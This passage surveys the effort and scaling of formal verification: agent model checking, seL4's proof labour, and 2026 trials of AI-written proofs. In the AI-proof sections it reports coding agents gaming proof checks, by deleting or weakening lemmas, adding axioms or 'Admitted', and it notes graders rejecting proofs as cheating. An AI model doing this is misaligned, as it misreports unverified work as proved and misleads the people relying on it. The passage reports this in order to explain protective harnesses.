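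The number of states can also depend on the tool. *Verse* (2026) covers scenarios in which several vehicles make decisions while the checker also calculates where they could be. One scenario with seven agents had 37 states and took 90 seconds. In another, with three cars, the checker explored 7 states with one method of calculating positions and 49 with another. The second method gives looser estimates, so the cars appear to meet conditions for changing their behaviour that the tighter estimates rule out. The second method was also 10 to 100 times slower. An unsafe scenario can appear to need very little computation because the checker stops at the first failure. One such run, with sensor noise, ended after a single state.

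### More goals and more rules

Yang and Holvoet varied the number of goals. They modelled three warehouse robots that carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to one drop-off point and compete for the right to enter each location. The robots' decisions are written in vGOAL, a language for specifying agents. A translator first generates all the states, and a standard checker, NuSMV, then tests the requirements. The rules stayed the same throughout, and only the lists of deliveries changed:

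| Deliveries | States | Generating the states | Checking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per robot, all from the same station | 1,799 | 90 s | 1.7 s |
| Two per robot, all from the same station | 8,484 | 18 min | 28 s |
| Three per robot, each robot using one station | 22,652 | 1 h 47 min | 3 min 40 s |
| Three per robot, each robot using both stations | 45,743 | 6 h 57 min | 24 min |

Between the first row and the last, the number of states increased 25-fold and the time to generate them 277-fold. The last two rows both have nine deliveries, but mixing the stations doubled the number of states and almost quadrupled the time. In another run, five deliveries from both stations produced 9,975 states, more than six deliveries from one station. The number of goals is therefore as unreliable a measure of an agent's size as the number of rules. Generating the states took about 94% of the time in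 the longest run, so making the checking instant would have saved less than half an hour of a run that took more than seven hours.

Extra rules multiply the states if the agent may apply them in any order. Suppose five rules are ready to fire and each adds a different fact to the agent's memory. If any of them may fire next, the agent can pass through 32 different sets of facts, compared with six if the order is fixed. In *Verifying Requirements for Resource-Bounded Agents*, Rakib (2011) studied how much time, memory and communication teams of such agents need to reach a conclusion. From a complexity analysis and experiments with standard model checkers, he concluded that problems of a reasonable size were unlikely to be tractable unless one reduced the branching.

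Rakib proposed two ways to do so. The designer can specify the order in which an agent applies its rules, as in the example with five rules. The designer can also replace some agents in a team with short temporal formulas that describe only their outward behaviour, so the checker does not have to model their reasoning. Both methods require information about the agents, because a fixed order is justified only if the real agent follows it, and a formula only if the agent it replaces behaves as described.

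### Making the checks cheaper

AJPF spends most of its time generating states, and it normally generates them again for every requirement. Dennis, Fisher and Webster, in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, changed AJPF so that it could generate the states once and export them to SPIN. They tried this on the leader agent with six requirements of increasing length. The first was that the leader never believes something bad has happened. Each of the next four added the assumption that one more satellite responds to its orders, and the sixth added an assumption about the square formation.

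Exporting saved no time when checking a single requirement. AJPF alone took 11 minutes 20 seconds for the first requirement and 22 minutes 14 seconds for the fifth, and the times with SPIN were almost the same. SPIN itself took only 4 seconds of the total for the first and 16 for the fifth. The times grew mainly because AJPF had to track nine simple statements for the fifth requirement, compared with one for the first.

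The saving comes from reusing the exported states. Those generated for the fifth requirement already record every belief that the first four mention, so one export followed by five SPIN runs should take about 23 minutes, compared with 80 minutes for the five separate AJPF runs. AJPF could not check the sixth requirement because it ran out of stack memory while building the automaton. SPIN checked it in 24 seconds, after a 22-minute export. Exporting can therefore help with long requirements, such as the one AJPF could not check for three thrusters, but it does not make the agent's states quicker to generate.

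AJPF can also export to PRISM, which calculates probabilities. Webster and colleagues had already written a PRISM model of their aircraft by hand, with a sensor that detects an approaching object 95% of the time. The probability that the aircraft always responds correctly was only 87%, because a single missed object breaks the requirement.

Property-based slicing removes the parts of a program that cannot affect the requirement being checked. Dennis, Fisher and Webster had not yet tried it in AJPF, so they give no measured gain. They point out that slicing would be difficult to combine with exporting. An exported model is useful because it serves many requirements, and a slice made for one requirement may lack what the next one needs.

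Compositional verification has reduced checking time and the number of states, though on a small example. Dennis and colleagues took 78 seconds and 254 states to check their searching robot together with the robot that lifts the rubble. Checking each robot's part separately took 25 seconds and 80 states in total.

Yang and Holvoet use small models to find errors quickly. Their method first checks each robot alone, leaving out most repeated goals, and then checks the whole team with one goal per robot, in every combination. With three robots and two kinds of delivery, there are eight combinations. The two they timed took about 90 and 213 seconds to generate, compared with almost seven hours for the largest schedule. If a small model contains an error, the specification is faulty. But they do not prove that every faulty specification produces an error in a small model, so the full schedule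 could still be unsafe even if all the small checks pass.

Another approach is to simplify the system before generating any states. Jamroga (2025) writes in *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* that lossless abstractions typically reduce the number of states by up to a factor of ten, which often leaves too many. Jamroga's method simplifies the variables in the system's compact description, without first generating the full set of states. Developers can also design the agent to be easier to check. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) proposes a "Limited Instruction Set Agent", which can query a PRISM model of itself while running to predict where its choices might lead.

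Checking a model instead of the program remains by far the fastest option. *TraceFix* (2026) describes checks of coordination protocols for teams of agents, the largest of which had seven agents, 17 message channels and 7.7 million states. The median check took less than one second, and all finished within 60 seconds, so the largest covered at least 128,000 states per second. AJPF covered between three and four per second on the satellite with three unreliable thrusters. Check times in *TraceFix* did not grow with the number of states, but they eventually must, because an exhaustive search has to visit every state. The protocols also cover only the coordination between agents, while AJPF executes the reasoning behind each decision.

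Building the model takes skilled labour that AJPF avoids. For an email-sorting workflow of eight steps, *Agentproof* (2026) puts the hand-written SPIN model at about 60 lines, plus the requirements. Its own tool extracts the workflow from the agent's software with a single function call. The extracted graph records which step can follow which, so a checker can find a missing or unreachable step, but not a bad decision within a step.

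## Records of finished projects: the effort behind human-written proofs

When people write a proof instead of running a model checker, their labour is the main cost. The most detailed record of this work comes from seL4, an operating-system microkernel that a group in Sydney designed and verified between 2005 and 2009.

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a bug in it can damage everything else on the machine. A microkernel keeps this part very small and leaves the rest, such as device drivers, to ordinary programs. This is close to Fisher's reasoning that the critical part should be made small and then verified. The seL4 microkernel has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, so we can use its records to see how much effort it can take to verify one small critical part.

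### What the team proved

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the central result as functional correctness, which means that the C code can only do what the specification allows. The team worked in Isabelle with three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification gives the effect of each operation, the executable specification adds data structures and algorithms, and the third is the C code itself.

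The proof connects the abstract specification, the executable specification and the C code by refinement. One description refines another if the second allows everything the first can do. Suppose the abstract specification lets the scheduler run any ready thread, while the C code always takes the first one in a queue. Proving refinement then requires showing that the first thread in the queue is always ready. The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

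Such proofs depend on invariants. One invariant in seL4 is that every thread in the queue for the processor is able to run. Every kernel operation must preserve it, including operations written for other purposes.

The finished proof implies that the kernel never follows a null pointer, overflows a buffer or gets stuck in an endless loop. It also exposed 144 bugs in the C code, after testing and student projects had found 16. According to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group that did the work, the 2009 proof covered 7,500 lines of C but not the assembly code or the 1,200 lines that start the machine. It also assumed that the compiler and hardware were correct. The team later removed the compiler assumption by checking the compiled program against the C code, which took about two more person-years.

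### Where the labour went

Klein and colleagues divide the work up to the first complete proof as follows:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Tools, frameworks and proof libraries | 9 |
| Preparing the two specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 8 |
| Proof from executable specification to C | 3 |

The effort listed for the specifications is low partly because the team generated the executable one from a prototype in the programming language Haskell. The prototype took two person-years, which are listed under kernel development in the table.

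Proving invariants took 80% of the effort in the first refinement proof, or about 6.4 person-years, which is more than half of the 11 person-years for both refinement proofs. The second proof took less effort because the team could reuse those invariants and had almost none to prove about the C code. Klein and colleagues note that a 1970s project to verify a secure version of Unix also found that invariants took up most of the work.

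After the kernel was proved correct, proving further properties took less effort because the team could prove them about the abstract specification, and refinement ensured that many of them also held for the code. The proof that programs cannot change data without permission took 7.4 person-months, and the team estimates that working directly on the C code would have taken ten times as long. The confidentiality proof took 40.7 person-months because refinement does not automatically preserve confidentiality. The team had to remove choices that the abstract specification had left open, then repair the existing proofs.

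### Why the published totals differ

Writers put the effort at 25, 20, 12 or 11 person-years, mostly because they count different parts of the work listed in the table. The two refinement proofs took 11 person-years. Adding the specifications brings the total to 11.5, adding the tools brings it to 20.5, and adding the kernel itself brings it to 22.7.

Two sources explain the figure of 25 person-years differently. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* describes it as the effort spent on verification, including exploratory work and models the team later abandoned, with about 12 person-years for the kernel proof itself. *Proof Statistics* describes it as the total for design, documentation, implementation and verification. Both predate the more careful accounts of 2014, which still give only conservative estimates for the original proof. The team recorded weekly hours only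 for some later work.

Sources also differ on the length of the proof. *Proof Statistics* gives 200,000 lines and describes them all as manually written. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's developers, corrects this in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), explaining that the 200,000 lines include software-generated proofs and that people wrote 165,000. Of these, 110,000 belong to the first refinement proof and 55,000 to the second.

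The best starting point for estimating the effort and length of a similar proof with existing tools is 11 person-years and 165,000 lines. A team that had to build its own tools would need to plan for closer to 20 person-years.

### Cost per line

Klein and colleagues put the total cost at $362 per line of code for 22.7 person-years of work. Klein had earlier given a figure of about $700 per line for 25 person-years. The two labour totals differ by only a tenth, so most of the gap in cost must come from the assumed price of labour. At 8,700 lines of code, the earlier figure works out to about $244,000 per person-year and the later one to about $139,000.

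For comparison, an industry rule of thumb is that certifying software to level 6 of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security, costs $1,000 per line. (The team's 2009 paper gave $10,000, which Klein and colleagues later called "an embarrassing typo".) Even level 7, the highest, does not require a formal link between the design and the code. The seL4 proof was therefore cheaper than certification and gave stronger evidence about the code. Klein concedes that the comparison is not entirely fair, because certification concentrates on security and includes work other than verification.

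How much more effort seL4 took than ordinary software depends heavily on what one counts. SLOCCount, a program that estimates development effort from the amount of code, gives four person-years for a kernel of this size. The actual total of 22.7 is between five and six times as much, and *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, gives "a factor of five". The factor of two in the 2014 paper compares the same four person-years with a forecast of eight for building and verifying another such kernel. In *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), Heiser gives a factor of two to three, but he leaves out the tools and compares seL4 with Pistachio, an earlier microkernel that took about six person-years. The seL4 proof took about nine times as much labour as designing and writing the kernel.

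### Keeping the proof up to date

A change to the kernel can invalidate parts of its proof. The team runs a program after every change that checks all the proofs and finds those that need repair. Klein and colleagues report how much labour some of these repairs took:

| Change | Extent | Effort to verify again |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day's programming | 2–3 days |
| System call combining existing calls | A day's design and programming | Under a quarter of a person-month |
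| New way of managing the scheduler's queue | Small changes to almost every use of the scheduler | 9 person-months |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the Haskell code changed, 37% added | 1.5–2 person-years |

The reply permissions affected little code but took 17% as much effort as the original proof. The kernel already had other kinds of permissions, and many conditions had to hold for one to be created or deleted safely. The kernel created a reply permission whenever a program received certain messages and deleted it after one use, so the team had to prove those conditions in many new places. Some turned out to be false, so the team had to change existing invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

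The effort these repairs take influences what the developers change. In 2014, the verified version of seL4's fastest message path took 227 processor cycles, while an unverified version took 188. The team was sure it could verify the faster version but did not think every small gain was worth the work. It also accepted interrupt response delays about ten times longer than seemed achievable. Shortening them would have meant letting more operations pause halfway, which required extra invariants that were "hard and costly to prove".

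Klein and colleagues say that maintaining the verified kernel does not involve fixing implementation bugs, which are normally a frequent reason for changing code. The proofs still grew to more than 600,000 lines as the team added features and security properties.

### Does effort grow with the square of size?

The group used its records to look for ways to predict how much effort a proof takes. *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing*, by Staples, Kolanski and colleagues, counted the lines of specification and code that each function in seL4's interface uses. The two grew roughly in proportion, with a correlation of 0.95 between the executable specification and the C code. Function points, an industry measure of how much a program does, had a correlation of only 0.19 with the amount of code.

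Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) then compared proof length with labour in nine projects connected with seL4. The relationship was also linear and accounted for about 91% of the variation in effort (R² ≈ 0.91). The slope was different when they looked at individual contributions instead of whole projects. The original seL4 proof took 11 person-years for 165,000 lines, or about 15,000 lines per person-year.

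The third relationship is between the size of a lemma's statement and the size of its proof. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, examined 15,018 lemmas (intermediate results in a larger proof) from six proof projects, four of which concerned seL4. They found that within each project, proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size. They measured statement size by counting the distinct definitions needed to understand the statement, including the definitions on which those depend. They measured proof size by counting the lines needed to establish the lemma, including the proofs of any lemmas it used from the same project.

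In *Automation for Proof Engineering*, Matichuk (2018) reports that R² for the initial fit ranged from 0.154 to 0.845, and explains that some statements mention more than their proofs need. For example, fully understanding the statement "the kernel meets its specification or it does not" requires every definition in the specification, but its proof is one line of logic that would work for any claim. Matichuk therefore also used an "idealised" size, which leaves out definitions the proof never uses. The example statement has an idealised size of two, for "or" and "not". With idealised sizes, R² rose to between 0.73 and 0.937.

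One can calculate the idealised size only after finishing the proof, so it helps explain the effort behind past proofs but cannot predict the effort a new one will require. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* suggests that an engineer could approximate this size in advance by removing obviously irrelevant definitions.

According to Matichuk, the growth is quadratic because every feature of the kernel must preserve every invariant. Ten features and ten invariants give 100 things to prove. If the kernel doubles in size and each new feature brings its own invariant, there are 20 of each and 400 things to prove. Doubling the features without adding invariants would give only 200. An agent's rules could have the same problem because they read and change a shared set of beliefs, so any rule might break an invariant that another rule relies on.

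Together the three relationships suggest that effort grows with the square of the specification's length. If a specification twice as long produces statements twice as large, the proof should be four times as long and take four times the labour. But the first study counted lines of specification for each kernel function, while the third counted definitions in each lemma. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had shown that these two measures grow together. The lemmas are also not independent observations, because the proof of a large lemma includes the proofs of many smaller ones.

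The curves also differ between projects, as the main theorems of three seL4 proofs show:

| Proof | Idealised statement size | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Invariants of the abstract specification | 949 | 32,214 |
| First refinement | 1,746 | 67,856 |
| Access control | 1,083 | 8,116 |

The access-control theorem has a larger statement than the theorem about invariants, but its proof is only a quarter of the size. It relies on invariants from the earlier project, and Matichuk does not count their proofs again. An estimate based only on the statement would not account for this reuse.

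The quadratic relationship is less reliable outside software verification. In *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues tested it on an archive of 215 Isabelle projects. Only 50 had an R² above 0.7, and about half either fell below 0.5 or had too few lemmas to analyse. The best fits were mostly in software verification, which suggests the pattern is real there. But even among these, the coefficient on the squared statement size ranged from 0.07 to 21.29. For a statement with 100 definitions, the squared term alone would give anywhere from 700 to about 213,000 lines of proof, depending on the project.

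seL4's own growth provides a further test. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces enlarged the Haskell prototype by 37%. If effort grew with the square of size, the larger kernel should have taken 88% more effort in total, but the extra work came to only 32% of what the team had already spent. This looks linear, or even slightly better. The earlier work may have included learning and preparation that the team did not have to repeat, and the new features needed few changes to existing invariants. The reply permissions had the opposite effect, since less than 5% of the code took 17% of the effort. How strongly a feature interacts with the rest of the kernel seems to matter more than how many lines it has.

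No formula can predict the proof effort for every program. Matichuk gives the example of a short program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Proving that it never finds one is as hard as proving the theorem, which took more than 350 years. But a program of 100,000 complicated lines is trivial to verify if it is meant to stop immediately and does.

### Heiser's objection to proof-to-code ratios

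Researchers often compare verification projects by the number of lines of proof per line of code. seL4 has about 19, and Ironclad, a system written and verified in Dafny, has about five. By this measure, Ironclad's verification may seem about four times as efficient.

Heiser calls the ratio of proof to code "a meaningless metric". Proving a stronger requirement about the same code takes a longer proof, so a project can have a low ratio because its authors proved less. The ratio is also a fair way to compare projects only if proof length grows in proportion to code length. If proofs grow with the square of the specification, larger systems will have worse ratios even when their authors work equally well.

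Heiser therefore also lists the length of each specification. His figures for four systems, in thousands of lines, appear below with two predictions of proof length, scaled from seL4. One assumes that proof length is proportional to specification length, and the other that it is proportional to the square of specification length.

| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Linear prediction | Quadratic prediction |
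|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | – | – |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 47 | 13 |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 57 | 20 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 118 | 84 |

The quadratic prediction is close for SeKVM, which runs virtual machines, but CertiKOS, another operating-system kernel, has seven times as much proof as predicted. Heiser calls the CertiKOS proof surprisingly large for its specification. The linear prediction is off by a factor of about two for both systems. Ironclad's proof is shorter than either prediction, probably because an automatic solver did much of the proving, whereas people wrote the other three proofs in a proof assistant.

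The square of the code size better predicts the length of the two human-written proofs, giving 96,000 lines for CertiKOS and 33,000 for SeKVM. But Heiser considers a comparison with code meaningless, for the reason above, and with only three systems the match could be luck. The specifications are also in different languages, so a line of one may express more than a line of another. His table therefore supports his criticism of simple ratios better than it supports a quadratic law.

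Blanchette and colleagues report that proofs make up 44% of the text of CompCert, a verified C compiler, and the definitions of the compiler and its programming languages 24%. That is less than two lines of proof per line of definition, but the ratio depends heavily on what is counted. An ordinary line count of a compiler would leave out the languages' definitions. CompCert's developers also wrote most of the compiler inside the proof assistant, so they did not have to connect a specification to separate C code as the seL4 team did.

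Changing the programming language can also reduce the labour. Heiser's group wrote a file system, BilbyFS, in a language whose compiler generates C code together with a proof that the translation is correct. Verifying two of its functions took 0.6 person-years per 1,000 lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. Heiser credits both the language and the file system's more modular design. The proof-to-code ratio would not fully show this gain, because the larger function has 300 lines of code and 5,700 of proof, the same 19-to-one ratio as seL4.

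### Ten times larger, ten times smaller

The difference between linear and quadratic growth is large at the scale of Fisher's "very large agents". For a system with a specification ten times as long as seL4's, or about 49,000 lines, starting from 11 person-years, linear growth gives 110 person-years and quadratic growth gives 1,100. A team of fifty would need about 2.2 years in the linear case and 22 years in the quadratic case.

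For a specification a tenth as long, linear growth gives 1.1 person-years and quadratic growth about six weeks. The quadratic estimate is probably too low, because some work does not shrink with the system. Heiser's table includes an unnamed system, verified with an automatic solver, that has only 600 lines of specification and 5,000 lines of proof. Scaling down quadratically from Ironclad would give about 1,000 lines of proof. Heiser suspects that in small systems, most of the effort is fixed or grows linearly. If so, keeping an agent small would avoid the steepest growth, but each further reduction would save less effort than quadratic scaling would imply.

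An agent may also be easier to verify than a microkernel of the same size. Klein writes that microkernels typically lack modularity and strong internal abstractions, which help proofs scale, and he expected application software to be a better target for verification. How far this applies to an agent depends on how much its rules affect one another. The figures also describe proofs that people wrote before AI systems began writing proofs about seL4.

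### Projects that did not finish

These records come from a handful of projects, and most of the labour figures come from one team working on one kernel. The team was unusually expert and chose a design that would be easier to verify. Its members also wrote most of the studies of its productivity.

The finished projects succeeded where many others did not. The secure Unix project of the 1970s completed 90% of its specification but only 20% of its proofs about the code, in five person-years. Two later projects, VFiasco and Robin, tried to verify kernels written in C++. They produced a precise model of much of the language but did not verify substantial parts of a kernel. Verisoft XT began a proof of Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs virtual machines, and eventually abandoned it for a small, idealised version. Klein and colleagues list these attempts as related work, but an unfinished proof has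 no final length or total effort to include in a regression. The average effort per completed proof, including failed attempts, is therefore probably higher than the average for successful projects alone.

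## Trials of AI-written proofs

People wrote most of the seL4 proof by hand, which is why its two main parts took 11 person-years. Large language models, AI systems trained on text and code, now write proofs of the same kind. In 2026 researchers used them to prove thousands of lemmas about concurrent programs, to verify an operating-system kernel and to rule out crashes in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Each proof now takes much less labour, but it is much harder to tell from these trials whether that labour grows more slowly with the size of the system than it used to.

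### How a model and a proof assistant work together

Researchers use a coding agent, a language model that can read and edit files and run commands, to write the proofs. It is not a rational agent in Fisher's sense, because it has no explicit beliefs or intentions that can be inspected. The agent writes a proof of a given statement, and the proof assistant checks each step. If a step fails, the proof assistant returns the line number, the error message and the unproved goal, and the agent revises the proof and tries again.

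Suppose an agent has to prove "if P and Q, then Q and P". It splits the conclusion into two goals, Q and P, but mistakenly uses P to prove Q. The proof assistant stops there and reports that Q still needs a proof. On the next attempt, the agent uses the right assumption and the proof assistant accepts the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls writing such proofs one of the best applications for language models, because the proof assistant catches any step they invent.

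However, an agent that can edit the file can make it compile without proving the lemma. It can delete the lemma, weaken it, assume it as an axiom, or end the proof with "Admitted", which makes Rocq accept a statement without proof. Researchers therefore run the agent in a harness, a program that blocks such edits and confirms that the original statement is still there with a complete proof.

A wrong specification passes all of these checks. Suppose a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and the proof assistant will accept the proof, because it checks only that the proof establishes the specification, not that the specification matches what people wanted. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications,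 models and assumptions.

### Thousands of lemmas without an expert

Iris is a Rocq library for proofs about programs whose threads share memory. Such a proof has to cover every order in which the threads can act, and one lemma can take an expert hours or days. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, deleted the human-written proofs from Iris's four core modules and had Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the AI company Anthropic, write new ones. The agent could retry each lemma up to 30 times. They call the system Aria and also ran it on three other collections:

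| Collection | Lemmas | Proved at the first attempt | Most retries for one lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris core modules | 4,257 | 79.2% | 28 |
| Standard libraries of the Rust language | 217 | 73% | 13 |
| reglang, a theory of regular languages | 318 | 75.5% | 6 |
| Parts of Iris not yet translated into Lean | 72 | 90.3% | 1 |

Aria proved every lemma in all four projects. Earlier systems, which made the model follow a fixed proof strategy, had proved between 12% and 48% of their targets, with the lowest rate on reglang.

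However, Aria started from a great deal of human work. Iris's developers have refined the library for more than a decade, choosing the definitions, dividing the theory into lemmas and arranging them so that later ones can use earlier ones. Kan and colleagues kept all the statements, the surrounding definitions and the imported libraries, so Aria did not have to decide what the lemmas and invariants should say. In a new project, somebody has to make those decisions, and on seL4 the invariants took up more than half of the work on the two refinement proofs.

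Claude may also have seen the published Iris proofs in training. Kan and colleagues cut the agent off from the internet and the project's version history so that it could not look them up. They report that its proofs differ from the published ones except where a lemma has an obvious one-line proof. That is good evidence against copying, but a model can learn the idea of a proof and write it differently. The 72 Lean lemmas are a better test because no Lean proofs of them existed, although people had already published Rocq proofs of the same algebra.

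In the logs, the agent often looked for a similar lemma and adapted its proof, as a human expert would. A new project has far fewer such lemmas than a mature library.

The run on the Iris core took about 380 hours of model time, or 16 days, and required no human work beyond starting it. The average lemma took 5 minutes 21 seconds, and the slowest took 4.7 hours. The slowest lemma in the study, about a type of automaton in reglang, took 5.8 hours but only four retries. Kan and colleagues used a subscription, which they say made the experiments much cheaper than paying for each token (the unit of text that a model reads or writes). They do not report total tokens or spending, so readers cannot calculate a price per lemma.

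They also compared models on 40 lemmas with short proofs. Kimi K2.6, an open-source model, proved all 40 but took about seven times as long as Opus. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open model, also proved them all but used two to three times as many tokens as Kimi. But on lemmas whose proofs run beyond about 50 lines, Kimi often failed after 30 retries, whereas Opus managed proofs of more than 200 lines.

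### Whole repositories

Aria's lemmas came one at a time from an already organised library. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do the organising themselves. Its benchmark has 43 Lean projects, with 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications. The projects are adapted from real repositories, most of them written in Python and the rest in Rocq, Dafny or Verus, a verifier for Rust. Earlier benchmarks on this scale, such as VeruSAGE-Bench with its 849 tasks from eight verified Rust systems, supply the finished code and require only proofs. Vero includes that kind of test and adds one in which the agent writes both the code and the proofs.

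A repository counts as solved only if the agent proves all of its specifications, since an unproved one may hide a bug. Each run had 90 minutes:

| Model | Solved, writing code and proofs | Solved, writing proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

No model solved ten of the repositories in either mode. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, have come out since, so the best score today is probably higher. The pattern of failures is more useful than the score.

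GPT-5.5 at its higher setting proved 87.3% of the specifications when it also wrote the code. The average repository has 63 specifications. If each had an independent 87.3% chance of success, the agent would prove every specification in a repository of that size about once in 5,000 tries, but it did so in 27 of 43 repositories. The failures were therefore clustered. Nine of the 16 unfinished repositories had more than ten unproved specifications, and Ye and colleagues found that these specifications usually depended on the same few missing invariants.

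Ye and colleagues found that, within a repository, mentioning another module made a specification little harder to prove. The failure rate was 14.9 percentage points higher for specifications that use one of the supplied definitions, and 11.7 points higher for those that call the same function repeatedly. These measurements suggest a different reason for the difficulty than the one they give in their introduction, where they write that the unsolved cases concentrate on invariants that span modules, among other things. In a banking program, for example, the specification "a new account has a balance of zero" concerns one call, while proving that no sequence of transfers changes the total amount of money requires an argument that covers any number of calls, even if all the code is in one file.

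Some proofs also need long chains of lemmas. Ye and colleagues measured the length of these chains in GPT-5.5's finished proofs, then checked how often the other runs succeeded on the same specifications. Where GPT-5.5 had needed no extra lemma, the other runs succeeded 80.1% of the time in proof-only mode and 83.9% when they also wrote the code. Where it had needed a chain of four or more, the rates were 39.1% and 50.6%. In completed repositories, lemmas the agent had devised itself made up more than 70% of the typical proof, and nearly all of these repositories used at least one such lemma for several specifications. Iris's developers had already done the work of devising such lemmas for Aria.

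Extra time helped the best agent only slightly. It solved 25 repositories in the first 45 minutes and two more in the next 45. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were still writing proofs when time ran out, so a longer limit might have helped them more.

Proofs were sometimes easier when agents wrote the code as well. In five runs, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications. The agents proved all 250 specifications for the simpler algorithms, compared with 201 for the originals. This applies Fisher's idea to code by designing the program so that somebody can verify it. But in 17 other cases, an agent solved a repository when the code was supplied and failed when it had to write the code itself. The reverse happened in 13 cases.

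The harness was also needed. For 14% of the specifications that GPT-5.5 left unproved at its higher setting, the grader had rejected its proof as cheating.

### A kernel in 102 days

The most direct comparison with seL4 comes from MIT. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. It is a little shorter than seL4 but includes a file system and runs on several processor cores at once. Its developers had not designed it for verification. The work took 102 days from the first idea to the finished theorem.

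The main theorem describes what can appear on the screen. If the user types "echo hello world", the only possible output is "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The proof had to cover every order in which eight cores and the attached devices can act, and a power failure at any moment. It applies to the compiled kernel, so the compiler is not part of the trusted base (the unproved parts that must be correct for the theorem to hold on a real machine). The trusted base includes Rocq's checker and the hardware model, which follows RISC-V, an open processor design. The proof exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official RISC-V model.

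The theorem limits what the system may print but does not require it to print anything, so a computer that froze would satisfy it. The theorem also does not show that one program cannot read another's data, a property that took the seL4 team 40.7 person-months to prove.

Claude wrote the proofs and many of the intermediate specifications, while the authors planned the framework and were heavily involved in designing its layers and abstractions. Together, their prompts were about three times as long as the paper. Because Rocq checks the proofs, the authors did not have to read them and spent most of their effort on design.

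If both authors worked on it for all 102 days, the total is about one person-year, compared with 20.5 for the seL4 proofs, specifications and tools. Some of the saving comes from earlier work, since Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on Iris and an existing model of RISC-V, whereas the seL4 team had to make many of its own tools. The theorems also differ, and the total may leave out time contributed by other people. Still, a factor of around 20 is hard to explain by better libraries alone.

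The proof is much longer than seL4's. The whole development has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or 240 per line of the kernel, compared with 19 for seL4. This is partly because the development also covers the framework and several user programs, and works at the level of single machine instructions. Length may matter less when nobody has to write or read the proof, but a computer still has to check it.

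### One requirement for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the formal-methods company Theorem that covered far more code but proved much less about it. The code came from libraries in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source software on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to the library. Claude's task was to prove that no input could make the compiled program crash. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

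EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for each of the 239 entry points, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The guarantee covers inputs under 64 MB on a model of a RISC-V computer running Linux. There are about $2^{512{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, so testing could never cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

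The proofs still have considerable limits. An image-decoding library could return the wrong picture every time and still exit normally. The proofs do not cover functions that the entry points never use, and they apply only to RISC-V machine code. Most phones and laptops run different machine code, compiled from the same source, that would need its own proof.

Published figures for the length of these proofs conflict. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports on the project itself, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion lines of Rocq in passing, in an essay about what verification can achieve. Smith's 180 million lines come to about 750,000 per entry point. A billion would come to 4.2 million per entry point, more than twice the length of the whole xv6 proof, for a property as simple as not crashing. The lower figure is therefore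 the better one to use, although the two writers may have counted different things.

The project avoided the usual work of specifying what each of the 123 libraries should do, because "does not crash" means the same for every library. But an agent's requirements are usually specific to that agent, such as the rule about when the search-and-rescue robot may leave an area.

*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes work on a single large program, CPython, which runs almost all Python code. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote its functions in Lean, tested each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then proved theorems about the copy. A second agent reviewed the result. By November 2026 the project had produced 613,318 lines of Lean and 418 bug reports, and it covered 16% of the program. The theorems apply to the Lean copies, and only the tests connect the copies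 to the C code. This is the same compromise as checking a hand-written SPIN model of an agent instead of running its actual program in AJPF.

If the remaining 84% needed as much Lean per function as the part already covered, all of CPython would take about 3.8 million lines. But the agents had finished all of the grammar rules and only 10% of the interpreter's core, so the share of the program they had covered is a poor estimate of the share of the work they had done.

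### Computing time for search and for checking

An AI model may need many attempts to find a proof, and the proof assistant has to check every attempt. Both steps use computing time, but Kan and colleagues' 380 hours include only the time the model spent reasoning and writing. Their harness stops any proof step that runs for more than five minutes, which shows that checking is not always quick.

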